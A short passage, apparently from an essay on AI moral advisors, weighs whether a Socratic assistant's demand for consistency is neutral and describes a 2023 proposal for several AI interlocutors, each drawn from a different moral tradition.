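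A deeper objection is that the assistant's standards may not be neutral, even if it only asks people to be consistent, define their terms and support claims with evidence. Someone who thinks that conflicting obligations can both be real will not accept that every inconsistency needs to be fixed. An assistant that keeps returning to the conflict until she resolves it has taken a side on whether it needs resolving.

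Richard Volkman and Katleen Gabriels responded in 2023 by extending the idea to several AI interlocutors, each with a point of view from a different moral tradition. The judge could take her conflict to one that gives the most weight to consequences, then to one that gives the most weight to loyalty. Unlike debaters, none of them would have to win. She would still have to decide which to consult first, and the hospital could also vary that order from judge to judge.
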